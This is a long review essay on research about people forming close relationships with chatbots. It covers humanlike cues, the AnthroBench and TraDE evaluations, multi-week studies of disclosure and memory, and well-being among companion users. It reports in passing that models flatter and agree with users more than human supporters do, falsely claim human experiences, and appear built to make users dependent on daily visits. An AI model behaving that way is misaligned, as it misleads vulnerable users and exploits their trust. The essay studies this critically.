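They had no overall effect on trust either. In a game with real rewards, people could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot. They entrusted almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations), and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations. This makes sense if trust depends on whether people think a system is capable and shares their goals, since neither judgement changed.

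People did write more to the most humanlike version of the chatbot, by 0.25 standard deviations, although the paper describes this measure as the number of messages in one place and their average length in another. That version also wrote more itself, so people may partly have been matching how much it wrote.

Some countries differed from the average. In Brazil, humanlike design made people more inclined to use the AI again, see it as a friend and say they trusted it. In Japan, all three measures fell when the chatbot was presented as humanlike but had a factual manner. The same mismatch seemed to put people off in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. But these comparisons were exploratory, with only about 100 people per version in each country. The conversations were also about food and other everyday topics, which give people little reason to need a confidant.

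The result for trust may not apply to every machine. Zhou, Zhao and Zhao (2025), in *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, pooled earlier studies and found that humanlike design had a stronger effect on trust when the machine acted as a servant than as a collaborator, and in remote interaction than on site.

In a separate study of 1,100 people in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked what had made GPT-4o seem human or not. People most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32 percent), how well it understood their perspective (24 percent) and how fast it replied (23 percent). Fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness, but 75 percent placed the chatbot on the conscious side of a rating scale when asked about it directly. The question may have suggested the idea, or some people may have taken "conscious" to mean something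 like attentive. Either way, a high rating for mind does not show that people were thinking about the chatbot's mind as they talked to it.

### Counting humanlike behaviour with AnthroBench

Designers can choose a chatbot's name and picture, but the language model also produces humanlike cues as it talks. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnthroBench, a test that counts 14 such behaviours.

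| Category | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Claims to be a person | Sentience, personal history, personal relationships, words such as "I" and "my" |
| Claims to inner states | Desires, emotions, agency |
| Claims to a body | Having a body, moving, sensing |
| Building a relationship | Empathy, validation, relating to the user's experiences, mentioning a friendship or romance with the user |

The test produces and scores conversations in four steps:

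1. The researchers wrote 120 casual questions to prompt these behaviours, such as what the chatbot had most enjoyed doing as a child.
2. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, adapted each question to eight scenarios, two each for friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning. This made 960 opening messages. In one, a user with burnout remembers how much easier childhood was and then asks the question.
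3. The same model also played the user. It sent the opening message and continued the conversation until the system under test had replied five times.
4. Three judge models from different companies checked every reply for 13 of the behaviours, each judging three times. A behaviour counted as present if at least two judges usually detected it. A simple word count covered the fourteenth, first-person pronouns.

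Ibrahim and colleagues tested four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. All four showed similar patterns of humanlike behaviour. Relationship-building was the most common category, and only validation and first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of each model's messages. Humanlike behaviour was most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching, where people are most likely to be looking for support.

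Claims of living a human life were rarer. In a sample conversation, a user who gets anxious at parties asks how the model copes. The model recommends deep breaths, which it says have helped it, and adds that it sometimes steps outside for a few minutes.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply. A humanlike reply also made another more likely in the next turn, especially when the chatbot claimed to have feelings or a body. A test of single replies would miss much of this, as would Dana if she judged a chatbot by its first answer.

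To check the test against people's impressions, the researchers had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to behave in humanlike ways often and the other rarely. People rated the first version as more humanlike (4.0 against 3.25 out of 5). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had talked to the first version would give the higher rating about 70 percent of the time. People were also more likely to describe that version in language normally used for a human.

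This supports the test as a measure of how human a model seems, but the instructions changed many behaviours at once, so the experiment can't show whether validation, pronouns or claims to a body made the difference. Nor can it show whether people would notice the small differences between ordinary models. It also did not measure closeness. The test has stayed in use longer than the models it was first used on, and Kwok and colleagues have looked for 13 of its behaviours in conversations about increasingly private matters, using different judges.

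AnthroBench also uses one name for two very different behaviours. A model might make a false claim about itself, such as that it steps outside at parties, or it might make a claim about the user, such as telling Dana that her disappointment is reasonable. Reis and Shaver would count the second as responsiveness, and it doesn't require the model to pretend it has a life. The tested models mostly did this.

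### When a machine says it has been hurt

The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, until they look almost human and suddenly seem eerie. He called this drop in liking the uncanny valley. Later experiments suggested that a machine's apparent feelings can cause the same unease. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) describes research in which people found a computer more unnerving when researchers said it could feel hunger and fear than when they said it could only plan and act.

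Jang and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's own claims have this effect. They gave 193 Korean students a scripted session with an AI counsellor called Cure, in which the students clicked on prepared replies. Cure's picture was either a photograph of a woman or a faceless device. When it discussed a problem such as academic stress, it gave objective facts, described a painful experience that someone else had confided to it, or described the painful experience as its own. With Dana, the last two would be "Someone told me how much it hurt to be passed over" and "It hurt me to be passed over".

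When Cure appeared as a faceless device, students' average intimacy rating rose from 3.25 out of 7 when it gave facts to 4.21 when it described someone else's pain, then fell when it claimed pain of its own. When Cure appeared with the woman's photograph, ratings generally rose as its claims became deeper. Trust and perceived authenticity followed similar patterns. Students did not find the deepest claims significantly more inappropriate, so inappropriateness probably does not explain the drop.

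In a separate check, 41 adults read all three kinds of statement and, as mind perception theory would predict, attributed more feeling to Cure as its claims became deeper (3.24, 3.78 and 4.34). However, greater attributed feeling did not reliably lead to greater intimacy. The match between the claim and the face also seemed to matter, as it did in Chen and colleagues' work.

The peak is less secure than the statistics suggest. Jang and colleagues excluded 21 people, all from the group in which the faceless Cure described someone else's pain, because many responses had arrived in a short time and looked unusual. That may have been the right decision, but the peak depends on that group, and they had not preregistered their analysis. The students also disclosed nothing about themselves, so the experiment tested how they reacted when a machine confided in them, not whether they would confide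 in it.

Regular users of companion chatbots may react differently. *Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) surveyed 82 users of Replika and 135 people who did not use companion chatbots in early 2023. In both groups, people who saw the chatbot as more conscious and humanlike tended to view it more positively. People who found Replika eerie would probably have stopped using it, which could explain the result among users. It cannot explain the result among non-users, but they were only imagining a relationship with a chatbot. Liking a chatbot may also lead people to see it as more conscious and humanlike, rather than the reverse.

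Cues can also backfire by leading people to expect too much competence. *From robots to chatbots*, a review of research on human-AI interaction, describes an experiment in which people had a supportive conversation with a chatbot. They judged it more harshly when it was introduced as an expert but gave generic replies. A chatbot without the expert label exceeded their expectations when its replies fitted what they had said, and they judged it favourably. People may therefore respond better to a chatbot with a modest introduction than to one with an impressive introduction, at least until they learn what to expect.

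### What people like about a machine

Some of a chatbot's attractions have no human equivalent. In *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 103 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, who had all used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. They also interviewed 30 heavy users. Replika's makers sell it as a companion and ChatGPT's makers present it mainly as an assistant, but people used each as both. Some wrote with Replika's help, and some confided in ChatGPT.

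Users of both valued humanlike qualities, such as emotional resonance and personalized replies. They also valued constant availability and unlimited tolerance, which no friend can offer.

These qualities can conflict with a more humanlike design. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made GPT-4o's reply speed uneven because people take longer over some replies than others, but someone who turns to a chatbot because it is always ready may not want it to hesitate. Pretending to lose patience would make a chatbot even more humanlike, but would remove one of the qualities these users liked best.

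Manoli and colleagues found that many participants became deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities such as sentience. They call this "bounded personhood" and describe it as a tension that users struggled with. People can therefore become attached to a chatbot without firmly believing that it has a mind. The study cannot show how common such attachment is, because its participants had all chosen to use a chatbot heavily.

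### Which cues depend on an attributed mind

The effect of claimed feelings depends most directly on whether people attribute a mind to the AI. "That hurt me too" can comfort Dana as a shared feeling only if she believes, at least for a moment, that the AI was hurt. Faces seem to work partly the same way, but their effect on disclosure may come from a simpler sense of being watched.

A good question, an accurate summary of her problem, or a chatbot's availability at two in the morning can help Dana even if she holds no such belief. The lack of a face may help because it makes a judging mind less noticeable. It is less clear whether warm conversation works without that belief. In the cross-country experiment, humanlike design led people to write more without making them think the chatbot was more conscious, but the design did make the chatbot seem more humanlike in other ways.

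To test whether closeness to a chatbot depends on believing it has feelings, an experimenter could write equally warm and accurate replies with and without claims to feeling. One chatbot might tell Dana, "I feel terrible for you," and another, "You had every reason to expect that job." If she felt equally close to both but thought only the first could feel, her closeness would not depend on believing the chatbot had feelings. If she felt closer to the first, the experimenter would still need to find out whether she believed its claim or simply liked hearing it.

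## Whether closeness with a chatbot develops over weeks as it does between people

According to social penetration theory, closeness develops over time. If the theory applies to chatbots, people should tell a chatbot more private things in the fourth week than in the first, and feel closer to it as they do. Most experiments with chatbots last less than an hour, so they cannot test this. The first researchers who followed people for weeks came to opposite conclusions.

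### Mitsuku and Replika

Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University asked 118 people to chat with Mitsuku, a scripted chatbot, seven times over three weeks. After each conversation, participants filled in a questionnaire on measures including intimacy, empathy, self-disclosure and the quality of the interaction. Ratings fell from one conversation to the next, and feelings of friendship stayed low.

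In *Interview on chatbots* (van Zundert, 2019), Croes and Antheunis said that the participants, mostly students, had enjoyed meeting Mitsuku. They found it funny and were impressed by how much it knew. Then they noticed that it repeated itself, barely recalled earlier chats and sometimes gave incomprehensible or inappropriate answers. They did not feel that the conversations became more personal, as conversations with a new friend would. Mitsuku also kept mentioning that it was a robot, which the researchers thought got in the way.

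Studies of people using Replika, a companion chatbot, found a pattern much closer to that of relationships between people. Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2021), in *My Chatbot Companion*, concluded that users disclosed more once they trusted the chatbot, and that disclosing could strengthen the relationship. The same team interviewed 25 users over 12 weeks for *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (2022). The relationships formed gradually and mostly as social penetration theory predicts, but users differed in when they began to disclose and what happened afterwards. They tended to become attached if Replika could join in many kinds of activity and helped them reflect on themselves. Technical faults and unpredictable behaviour could end the relationship.

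Another 12-week study from this line of research, published in 2023, examined disclosure through questionnaires that 28 users answered every two weeks. Users talked with their chatbots about topics ranging from emotional problems to daily routines, but the range sometimes narrowed as the relationship matured, whereas Altman and Taylor expected it to widen. The depth of disclosure increased in at least four ways, depending on the rewards and costs that users saw.

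Users could also experience talk about daily activities, or a game of make-believe, as intimate. If Dana tells a chatbot every evening what she had for lunch, researchers who measure depth by topic would code the conversation as superficial, but she might find it as intimate as couples find the same kind of talk.

### Why the early studies disagreed

Mitsuku's limitations are an obvious explanation. According to *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other*, social chatbots of that generation usually could not refer to earlier conversations, so they shared no history with the user. They also gave everyone the same scripted answers. But Lee and colleagues' chatbot in Japan also followed a script, and students who heard its deeper disclosures felt closer to it after three weeks. It steered the conversation towards topics it could handle, while Mitsuku had to respond to whatever people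 said. People may therefore grow somewhat closer to a simple chatbot, as long as the conversation doesn't keep breaking down.

The participants also differed. Croes and Antheunis gave people a chatbot to talk to, while the Replika studies followed people who were forming relationships with Replika. People who found it dull had probably stopped using it, so they were less likely to be interviewed.

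*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to use a chatbot or to a control group, and found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But people who more strongly desired social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a greater effect on their interactions with family and friends. If such people are more likely to choose Replika, interviews with its users will make closeness look more common than it would be among people assigned a chatbot.

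The measures could also have contributed. Questionnaires after every chat are sensitive to fading novelty, while asking people in an interview how a relationship formed encourages them to describe one that did. *Can We Be Friends with GPT?* (2024), which reports 11 case studies of people and a chatbot based on GPT-4, argues that group averages describe friendship poorly because it develops so differently from person to person. An average can fall even as a few participants become close to the chatbot. Case studies can identify those participants but can't show how common they are.

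No study has tested these explanations against each other by randomly assigning people to Mitsuku or Replika and giving both groups the same questionnaires and interviews. But Lee and colleagues' result rules out the simplest version of two of them, because their students grew closer to a scripted chatbot they had not sought out.

### Disclosure grows more reliably than closeness

Later studies used language models, which lack many of Mitsuku's faults. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 American users of Replika and Character.ai, another companion service, about their own companions. They then had 110 of them talk once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot called Study Bot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had brief instructions to act as a companion, listen and keep its replies short. From the second week, it also had the text of earlier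 conversations.

Participants rated Study Bot on the same seven-point scales as their own companions. The table shows how far it lagged behind.

| Lead of people's own companion over Study Bot | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
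| Intelligence | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Capacity to feel | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that people's views of Study Bot converged towards their views of their own companions from the third week. Several measures are better described as recovering, though. Ratings of attachment and intelligence started close to those for people's own companions, fell in the second week, and then returned most of the way. People seem to have expected Study Bot to resemble the companion they knew, been disappointed, and then adjusted. Dropouts may also explain some of the recovery, because only 84 people stayed until the fourth week and those who disliked the chatbot had more reason to leave.

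The depth of disclosure, by contrast, hardly changed at first, but by the fourth week the gap had shrunk by almost half. One of the paper's tables describes this measure as diverging over time, although the numbers show the gap narrowing.

Hwang and colleagues also project that, after two to four more conversations, most of Study Bot's ratings would match those of the companions people had chosen for themselves. This projection is a poor guide to what would happen next, because it extends a curve fitted to four weeks of data, and the same curve would soon place Study Bot above those companions.

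A larger experiment found a steadier rise in closeness. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked people to talk with a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Among the 992 participants in the analysis, closeness to the model rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points between the first conversation and the last. Their ratings of how deep and intimate the conversations were rose by 0.11 points per session, and the amount of personal information in their messages also increased.

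The researchers chose each day's topic, which may explain some of the increase in depth. One topic was what people value in a healthy relationship, and another was their boundaries with a particular person, such as someone who drains their energy. If the more general topics came earlier, people's answers would have become more personal even if they felt no closer to the model.

In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) had 24 university students speak aloud with InteLLA, an animated agent running on GPT-4o-mini, for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. InteLLA retrieved details from earlier sessions and opened each new one by mentioning something the student had told it. After every session, students rated familiarity, comfort with disclosing, InteLLA's memory, the quality of the conversation and their enjoyment.

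Students' comfort with disclosing was the only measure that clearly grew, by 0.08 points per session on a seven-point scale, or about 0.7 points by the tenth session. Familiarity barely changed (0.005 points per session). Enjoyment may have risen slightly, but 24 students are too few to be sure.

In all three studies, people disclosed more deeply, or became more comfortable disclosing, as the conversations went on. Closeness rose clearly in only one of them. These results support social penetration theory's claim that disclosure deepens with time, but give less support to the idea that closeness grows along with it.

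Dana might tell a chatbot more each week simply because nothing bad has happened so far. In the theory's terms, her expected costs would have fallen, but the chatbot might not have become more important to her. Or she might be getting used to putting her feelings into words. A comparison group that wrote in a diary on the same days could help test this, but none of the three studies had one.

### Sudden changes between sessions

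The average can also hide how uneven a relationship is. Sumida and colleagues counted a "crash" when the change between sessions was at least one standard deviation below the average change, and a "surge" when it was at least one above. Familiarity, which was flat on average, crashed in 35 of 202 transitions and surged in 34.

Ordinary variation in how students felt or used the scale could produce these counts, so they don't show that relationships with AI have distinct turning points. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 16 percent of changes would fall beyond one standard deviation on each side, and familiarity crashed and surged about 17 percent of the time.

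Students' enjoyment stayed high after 21 of 28 sudden surges but returned to its earlier level after only 11 of 21 sudden crashes. Sumida and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but a simple comparison of the counts would not find it significant. If it holds up, a single conversation could do lasting good or harm. The researchers also tried to detect crashes from students' words, voices and faces, but their results were only slightly better than the crash rate alone would give.

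### What memory contributes

Theories of human relationships take for granted that people remember their earlier conversations. Someone who has told a friend about a promotion, for example, doesn't have to explain it again the next time they meet. Designers can build a chatbot with or without memory, so researchers can test what memory adds to closeness.

Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the model. One received summaries of the person's earlier conversations. Another received a summary of a long questionnaire about the person's life, habits and personality, completed before the study. The third received no personal information. Participants rated the first two as much more personalised, but closeness did not differ significantly between the versions. It averaged 4.18 with conversation summaries, 4.22 with the questionnaire and 4.16 with neither,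 and it grew at a similar rate in all three groups.

Memory may have affected what people revealed. The number of disclosures in their messages rose by about 0.25 per session with the memory version and 0.16 with the version that had no personal information. But people with the memory version did not describe their conversations as more intimate, and the difference in the average number of disclosures (3.34 against 3.04) narrowly missed statistical significance. They may have shared more details, but not more private ones, because the model gave them something to continue from.

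Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, in which access to past chats made people more likely to see an AI as a friend than as a tool, but did not make the AI more appealing or improve people's social and emotional health. People may therefore describe the relationship differently before their feelings about it change.

After the first session, people with either personalised version were less inclined to take the model's advice. This may be because both versions had instructions on how to personalise their replies, which, as Akbulut and colleagues note, the third version lacked. They also suggest that the model's apparent knowledge felt presumptuous, and a chatbot that knows too much too soon could put people off much as a stranger would. The instructions are the better explanation, because the memory version had nothing to remember yet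 and its disadvantage was still nearly as large as the questionnaire version's (0.34 points against 0.39).

In Sumida and colleagues' study, every student talked to a system with memory, so the evidence comes from how well students thought it remembered. When students rated its memory higher than usual after one session, they tended to be more comfortable disclosing in the next, and greater comfort went with greater enjoyment. Conversation quality was strongly linked to how much students enjoyed that conversation, but it did not reliably predict anything about the following session.

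However, the memory score combined two questions, whether InteLLA remembered past conversations and whether it understood the student. Understanding is one of Reis and Shaver's three parts of responsiveness, so feeling understood, more than being remembered, may have made students comfortable. The score also tended to rise after sessions that students had enjoyed, which suggests that their impression of InteLLA's memory depended partly on how they already felt about InteLLA.

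Forgetting can still keep a user from growing closer to a chatbot. One student said that InteLLA forgot the name of the student's cat and repeated questions. From then on, the student treated the sessions mainly as speaking practice and stopped trying to build a relationship.

Replika users seem more forgiving. Leyla Dogruel, Maria Nikolajczyk and two colleagues interviewed 12 of them for *Beyond Human Bonds* (2026). The users acknowledged that their chatbots had memory problems but did not find that these hindered the relationship much. Committed users may blame the software for forgetting, while newcomers may take it as a sign that nobody was listening.

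A chatbot's memory should matter more over periods longer than these experiments covered. After five days, Dana would have little to repeat to a chatbot without memory, but after a year she would have to explain her new job, her move and the argument with her sister again.

### How earlier disclosures change a model's replies

A friend's responses also change as the friend learns more. Once Ruth knows about the promotion, she may hear a passing remark about work differently. Kwok and colleagues tested whether language models do something similar, using a method called Trajectory-based Disclosure Evaluation (TraDE), published in October 2026. It examines single conversations and works in four steps:

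1. A language model plays the user. The researchers give it 42 characters, each combining one of six topics, such as career or family, with one of seven vulnerabilities, such as a fear of abandonment.
2. It writes messages at the researchers' four levels of depth, labelled D1 (public facts) to D4 (emotional vulnerability). Another model checks each message and sends it back if the depth is wrong.
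3. Each conversation follows a planned path. It may climb from D1 to D4, descend from D4 to D1, or stay at one depth throughout.
4. The researchers add the same message to the end of conversations with different histories. Three judge models then score the replies on 26 behaviours, such as showing empathy or accepting the user's view of a situation.

Since the last message is the same, any consistent difference between the replies must come from the history. Kwok and colleagues ran this test on four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Replies differed significantly in 119 of 832 comparisons (14 percent) after correction for the number of tests. They differed most often in whether the model accepted the user's account or questioned it (18 of 32 comparisons).

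In one example, a user says that work and climbing are taking up all their attention. The model Qwen3-32B praised this as a smart way to manage energy when the conversation had deepened gradually, but called it a "shield" against the user's real feelings when the conversation had been emotional from the start. The second reply could be perceptive or presumptuous, and a friend who knew as much about the user might give either reply.

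The order of the user's disclosures hardly mattered. When Kwok and colleagues rearranged the messages but kept the average depth and the deepest point the same, only 6 of 832 comparisons differed. Changing how deep the conversation went and how long it stayed there produced differences in 85 of 416 comparisons. The experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of duration or of how recently the deep disclosures occurred.

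This is quite unlike the human theory, in which the order of disclosures is central. A new acquaintance may back away if Dana shares her worst fear before saying what she does for a living. The models' later replies were much the same whether or not she had worked up to it, so she would meet little of the resistance that normally makes people open up more slowly.

### When the user steps back

People also retreat from private subjects, and a listener has to decide whether to follow. Kwok and colleagues compared eight models with human supporters from ESConv, a public collection of emotional support conversations. They matched the models' conversations with human ones in which disclosure had followed a similar path, then compared how the models' and supporters' behaviour changed as the conversations went on.

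The table shows how many of the eight models changed in a significantly different way from the human supporters. AnthroBench, the test of humanlike behaviour, and ELEPHANT, a test of flattery and excessive agreement, each have their own measure of validation.

| Behaviour | Disclosure deepens | Disclosure recedes | Deepens, then recedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the user's framing | 3 | 8 | 7 |
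| Agreeing with the user | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Validation (ELEPHANT) | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Validation (AnthroBench) | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Empathy | 5 | 4 | 8 |

For the first three behaviours, models differed from people most consistently when the user moved on from talking about their feelings. In one human conversation, a supporter told someone who feared failing a test that the anxiety was valid. When the person moved on to the result, the supporter asked what the score was, and offered reassurance again only when the person became self-critical.

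GPT-4.1 behaved differently in a conversation about renovating a loft. Early on, the user mentioned keeping the budget tight, and the model called it a smart move. Later, the user disclosed something emotional and then returned to the budget. The model was still responding to the emotion when it sympathised about how hard it must be and urged the user not to lose heart.

These effects fade slowly. When a conversation rose to D4 and then returned to public facts, 30 of the 38 initial differences from an entirely shallow conversation were still detectable four turns later, at a little over half their original size. For example, one user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks and then talked only about schedules and a portfolio. When the user mentioned having to find a project's marking guide, the model's reply included advice on what to do if the search set off another attack.

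Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants. Altman came to think that people in relationships want privacy as well as openness, and changing the subject is a polite way to ask for privacy. If Dana moves from the promotion to her holiday plans, Ruth can take the hint. A chatbot that kept comforting her about the promotion would make the subject harder to drop. But Dana might be glad that it had not forgotten, and Kwok and colleagues did not ask users which they would prefer.

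The pattern is also inconsistent across measures. The two measures of validation gave opposite results, and for empathy the models differed from people slightly less often when disclosure only receded than when it only deepened. The human and simulated conversations also covered different subjects. A more consistent difference was that, across all three paths, every model showed more empathy, validation and agreement than the human supporters did.

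### Order, pace and mutuality

Disclosure to language models tends to follow Altman and Taylor's order, from shallow to deep, but it doesn't have to. The Replika users began disclosing at different times, and people sometimes tell a machine private things in the first conversation because they aren't afraid of being judged. TraDE suggests that the machine would do little to discourage them.

There is less evidence about pace. The theory predicts that progress slows as a relationship deepens, but Akbulut and colleagues and Sumida and colleagues looked for a steady change per session, so they could not show whether progress slows. In Hwang and colleagues' study, after a single conversation with Study Bot, people's attachment to it was not significantly lower than their attachment to their own companions. Human friendship doesn't usually transfer to a stranger so fast. The more people liked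 their own companion, the more they tended to like Study Bot, which fits Gambino and colleagues' idea that people apply habits learned from one machine to the next. How quickly Dana becomes close to a new chatbot may depend a good deal on the chatbots she has used before.

The stage account fits chatbot relationships worst on mutuality. Dogruel and colleagues found that relationships with Replika passed through similar stages and that disclosure deepened them, but users benefited emotionally without expecting a mutual exchange. Their interviews support the idea that disclosure can bring someone closer to a partner who has nothing to disclose, although interviews with 12 users of one companion chatbot can't establish how often this happens.

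Users may be able to grow close to a chatbot without believing that it feels anything for them. Study Bot recovered most of the attachment it had lost by the fourth week, although people still rated its capacity to feel almost a point below their own companion's. In the survey about those companions, a sense of friendship was linked most consistently to the impression that the companion could think and act. A chatbot can therefore take part in something that looks like a developing friendship from Dana's side, although it has no deeper layers of its own for Dana to reach.

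## Where the comparison with close relationships breaks down

If Dana comes to feel close to a chatbot, she may still not get the benefits of being close to Ruth. The benefits of a close relationship could come from feeling close, which a chatbot can produce, or from what two people do for each other and ask of each other, which is harder to reproduce.

### Interdependence

Relationship scientists usually define a relationship by interdependence, not feelings. Two people are interdependent when each one's actions affect the other. In 1983, the psychologist Harold Kelley and colleagues called a relationship close if this influence is strong, frequent and long-lasting, and extends to many kinds of activity. By that definition, a couple raising a child have a close relationship even in a week when they strongly dislike each other.

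Interdependent people make demands on each other. If Ruth's mother falls ill, Ruth may need a lift to the hospital on the evening Dana had kept free for a job application. Dana can drive her, refuse or suggest that they leave later, and her choice will affect Ruth's week and what Ruth thinks of her. Over the years they learn what they can ask of each other.

In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) apply Kelley's definition to chatbots. They accept that a person and a chatbot are interdependent in a minimal sense, because each responds to the other. The table shows whether they also consider the relationship close.

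| What makes a relationship close | What they grant | What they find missing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong influence on each other | Chatbots can change users' moods and habits | Users can change only what the chatbot writes |
| Many kinds of activity | Conversations can be practical, emotional, playful or sexual | Chatbots can't share a meal, a child or the housework |
| Frequent contact | People can talk to a chatbot for hours every day | Longer or more complex conversations may require a subscription |
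| Long duration | Some users stay for months or years | Poor memory limits the history they share |

Most of these limitations are temporary or a matter of price. Smith and colleagues expect better memory and physical robots to remove several of them, and the memory problem was already shrinking when they wrote. They think the greatest difference is the uneven influence in the first row. Dana's messages affect the chatbot's replies, but she can't make the chatbot late for work, hurt its career or help it through an illness.

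A relationship can be close even when influence is uneven. A newborn baby can't return a favour, yet few relationships are closer than a parent's with a baby. But a baby needs a great deal, and meeting those needs changes the parent's life. A chatbot has no needs that Dana could meet, and this matters more than whether it can repay her.

### What chatbots can and cannot do for people

Smith and colleagues then ask whether chatbots can serve three purposes of close relationships: connection, support and personal growth. They use Reis and Shaver's model to assess connection, and conclude that chatbots can make some people feel understood, validated and cared for. In one survey they describe, 101 Replika users reported feeling closer, more satisfied and more supported in their relationship with Replika than in any human relationship except the one with a close family member, though people who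 felt otherwise had probably stopped using it.

Smith and colleagues think conversations with AI lack the experience of being chosen, which is close to Perry's point about limited time and attention. In an experiment they cite, people talked for 20 minutes with someone in person, someone online or Replika. The conversations with Replika had the most positive tone, but participants found the human partners more likeable and more responsive. This fits the idea that people value warmth more from someone who could have withheld it. But the experiment dates from 2022 or earlier, and participants may have preferred the human partners because Replika's replies were worse.

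Chatbots can provide only some kinds of support. They can offer sympathy at any hour, and they can give information and advice, though some of it may be false. They can't collect someone from the airport or give them a hug. Even their sympathy was unreliable in the recent past. In research published in 2023, experimenters sent five companion apps over 1,000 messages about crises such as suicidal thoughts, and more than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky.

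Smith and colleagues assess personal growth using self-expansion theory, which Arthur and Elaine Aron developed. In this theory, people want to grow, and a new partner helps by introducing them to unfamiliar interests and abilities and by accepting them while they try out new sides of themselves. A chatbot can provide the acceptance. Some users explore a sexual identity with one before telling anyone, and one socially anxious user said, "I blossomed after I met my Replika." But a chatbot that adapts to its user's personality offers less that is new. In a two-week study of new Replika users, the average conversation fell from 20 minutes on the first day to about 10 minutes from the third day on.

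People also benefit from giving. Smith and colleagues cite research in which people who supported others lived longer, and other research in which sacrificing for a partner brought positive emotions. Chatbots make only superficial requests, so their users miss the benefits of negotiating, compromising and sacrificing for someone else. *Chatbots and human-human relationships* (Keeler and Murphy, 2026) raises the possibility that people will socialise less if they can have the benefits of a relationship without the effort of maintaining it.

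The argument about giving is the most important part of the analysis, but its evidence comes from relationships between people. Healthy people are better able to help others, which may explain part of the link between helping and longer life. Sacrifice is also not always good for the person making it. And a chatbot could appear to have needs. Smith and colleagues say that some already appear to depend on the user's daily visits, which they regard as a way of making users dependent. Nobody knows whether caring for a simulated need would benefit Dana in any of the ways that driving Ruth to the hospital might.

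### Well-being among Character.AI users

If chatbots lack some of what makes close relationships beneficial, people who use them for companionship may not be better off. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues examined this in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). They surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, about their chatbot use, their friends and relatives, and their well-being. Of these participants, 237 also donated chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages in total.

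The researchers identified companionship in three ways. Only 11.8 percent of participants, or about 133 people, chose it as their main reason for using chatbots. But 51 percent used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe the relationship, and 92.9 percent of those who donated chats had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship.

All three measures were associated with lower well-being. People who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots scored 0.48 points lower than other users, after adjustment for intensity and length of use, age, gender and relationship status. The difference was 0.32 points when the measure was based on people's own descriptions. The paper calls these figures standardised, but the other values in its tables imply that they are points on the well-being scale. For comparison, single people scored 0.47 points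 lower than people with partners.

More intensive use, however, was associated with higher well-being. Besides time spent, the intensity scale described in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* included whether people were proud to say they used the chatbots and whether they would be sorry to lose them. An enthusiastic person might agree with such statements and also report being satisfied with life. In the donated chats, intensity was not significantly associated with well-being (−0.08).

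The researchers then tested whether the link between companionship and well-being depended on how intensively people used chatbots or how willing they were to disclose to them. They added interaction terms, which allow the slope to differ between groups. The interaction was −0.38 for disclosure and −0.31 for intensity. Each number is the difference between the slope for people who mainly wanted companionship and the slope for everyone else, not the effect of disclosure or heavy use itself. Adding it to the slope for everyone else gives the slope for people who mainly wanted companionship, as in this table.

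| Change in well-being that goes with | Other users | Companionship users |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more willingness to disclose | +0.08 | −0.30 |
| One standard deviation more intensive use | +0.30 | −0.01 |

More disclosure was associated with lower well-being only among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship. Among the large majority who used them mainly for something else, it was associated with very slightly higher well-being, a result that only just reached significance (p = .049). However, companionship users who used chatbots heavily were no worse off than those who used them lightly. The gap between the two groups was wider among heavy users because heavy use was associated with higher well-being among everyone else.

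Both interactions also depend on the definition of companionship. When it was based on people's descriptions of the relationship, which put about half the sample in the companionship group, neither interaction was significant (−0.11 for disclosure and 0.01 for intensity). The general link between companionship and lower well-being is much better supported than the claim that disclosure strengthens that link.

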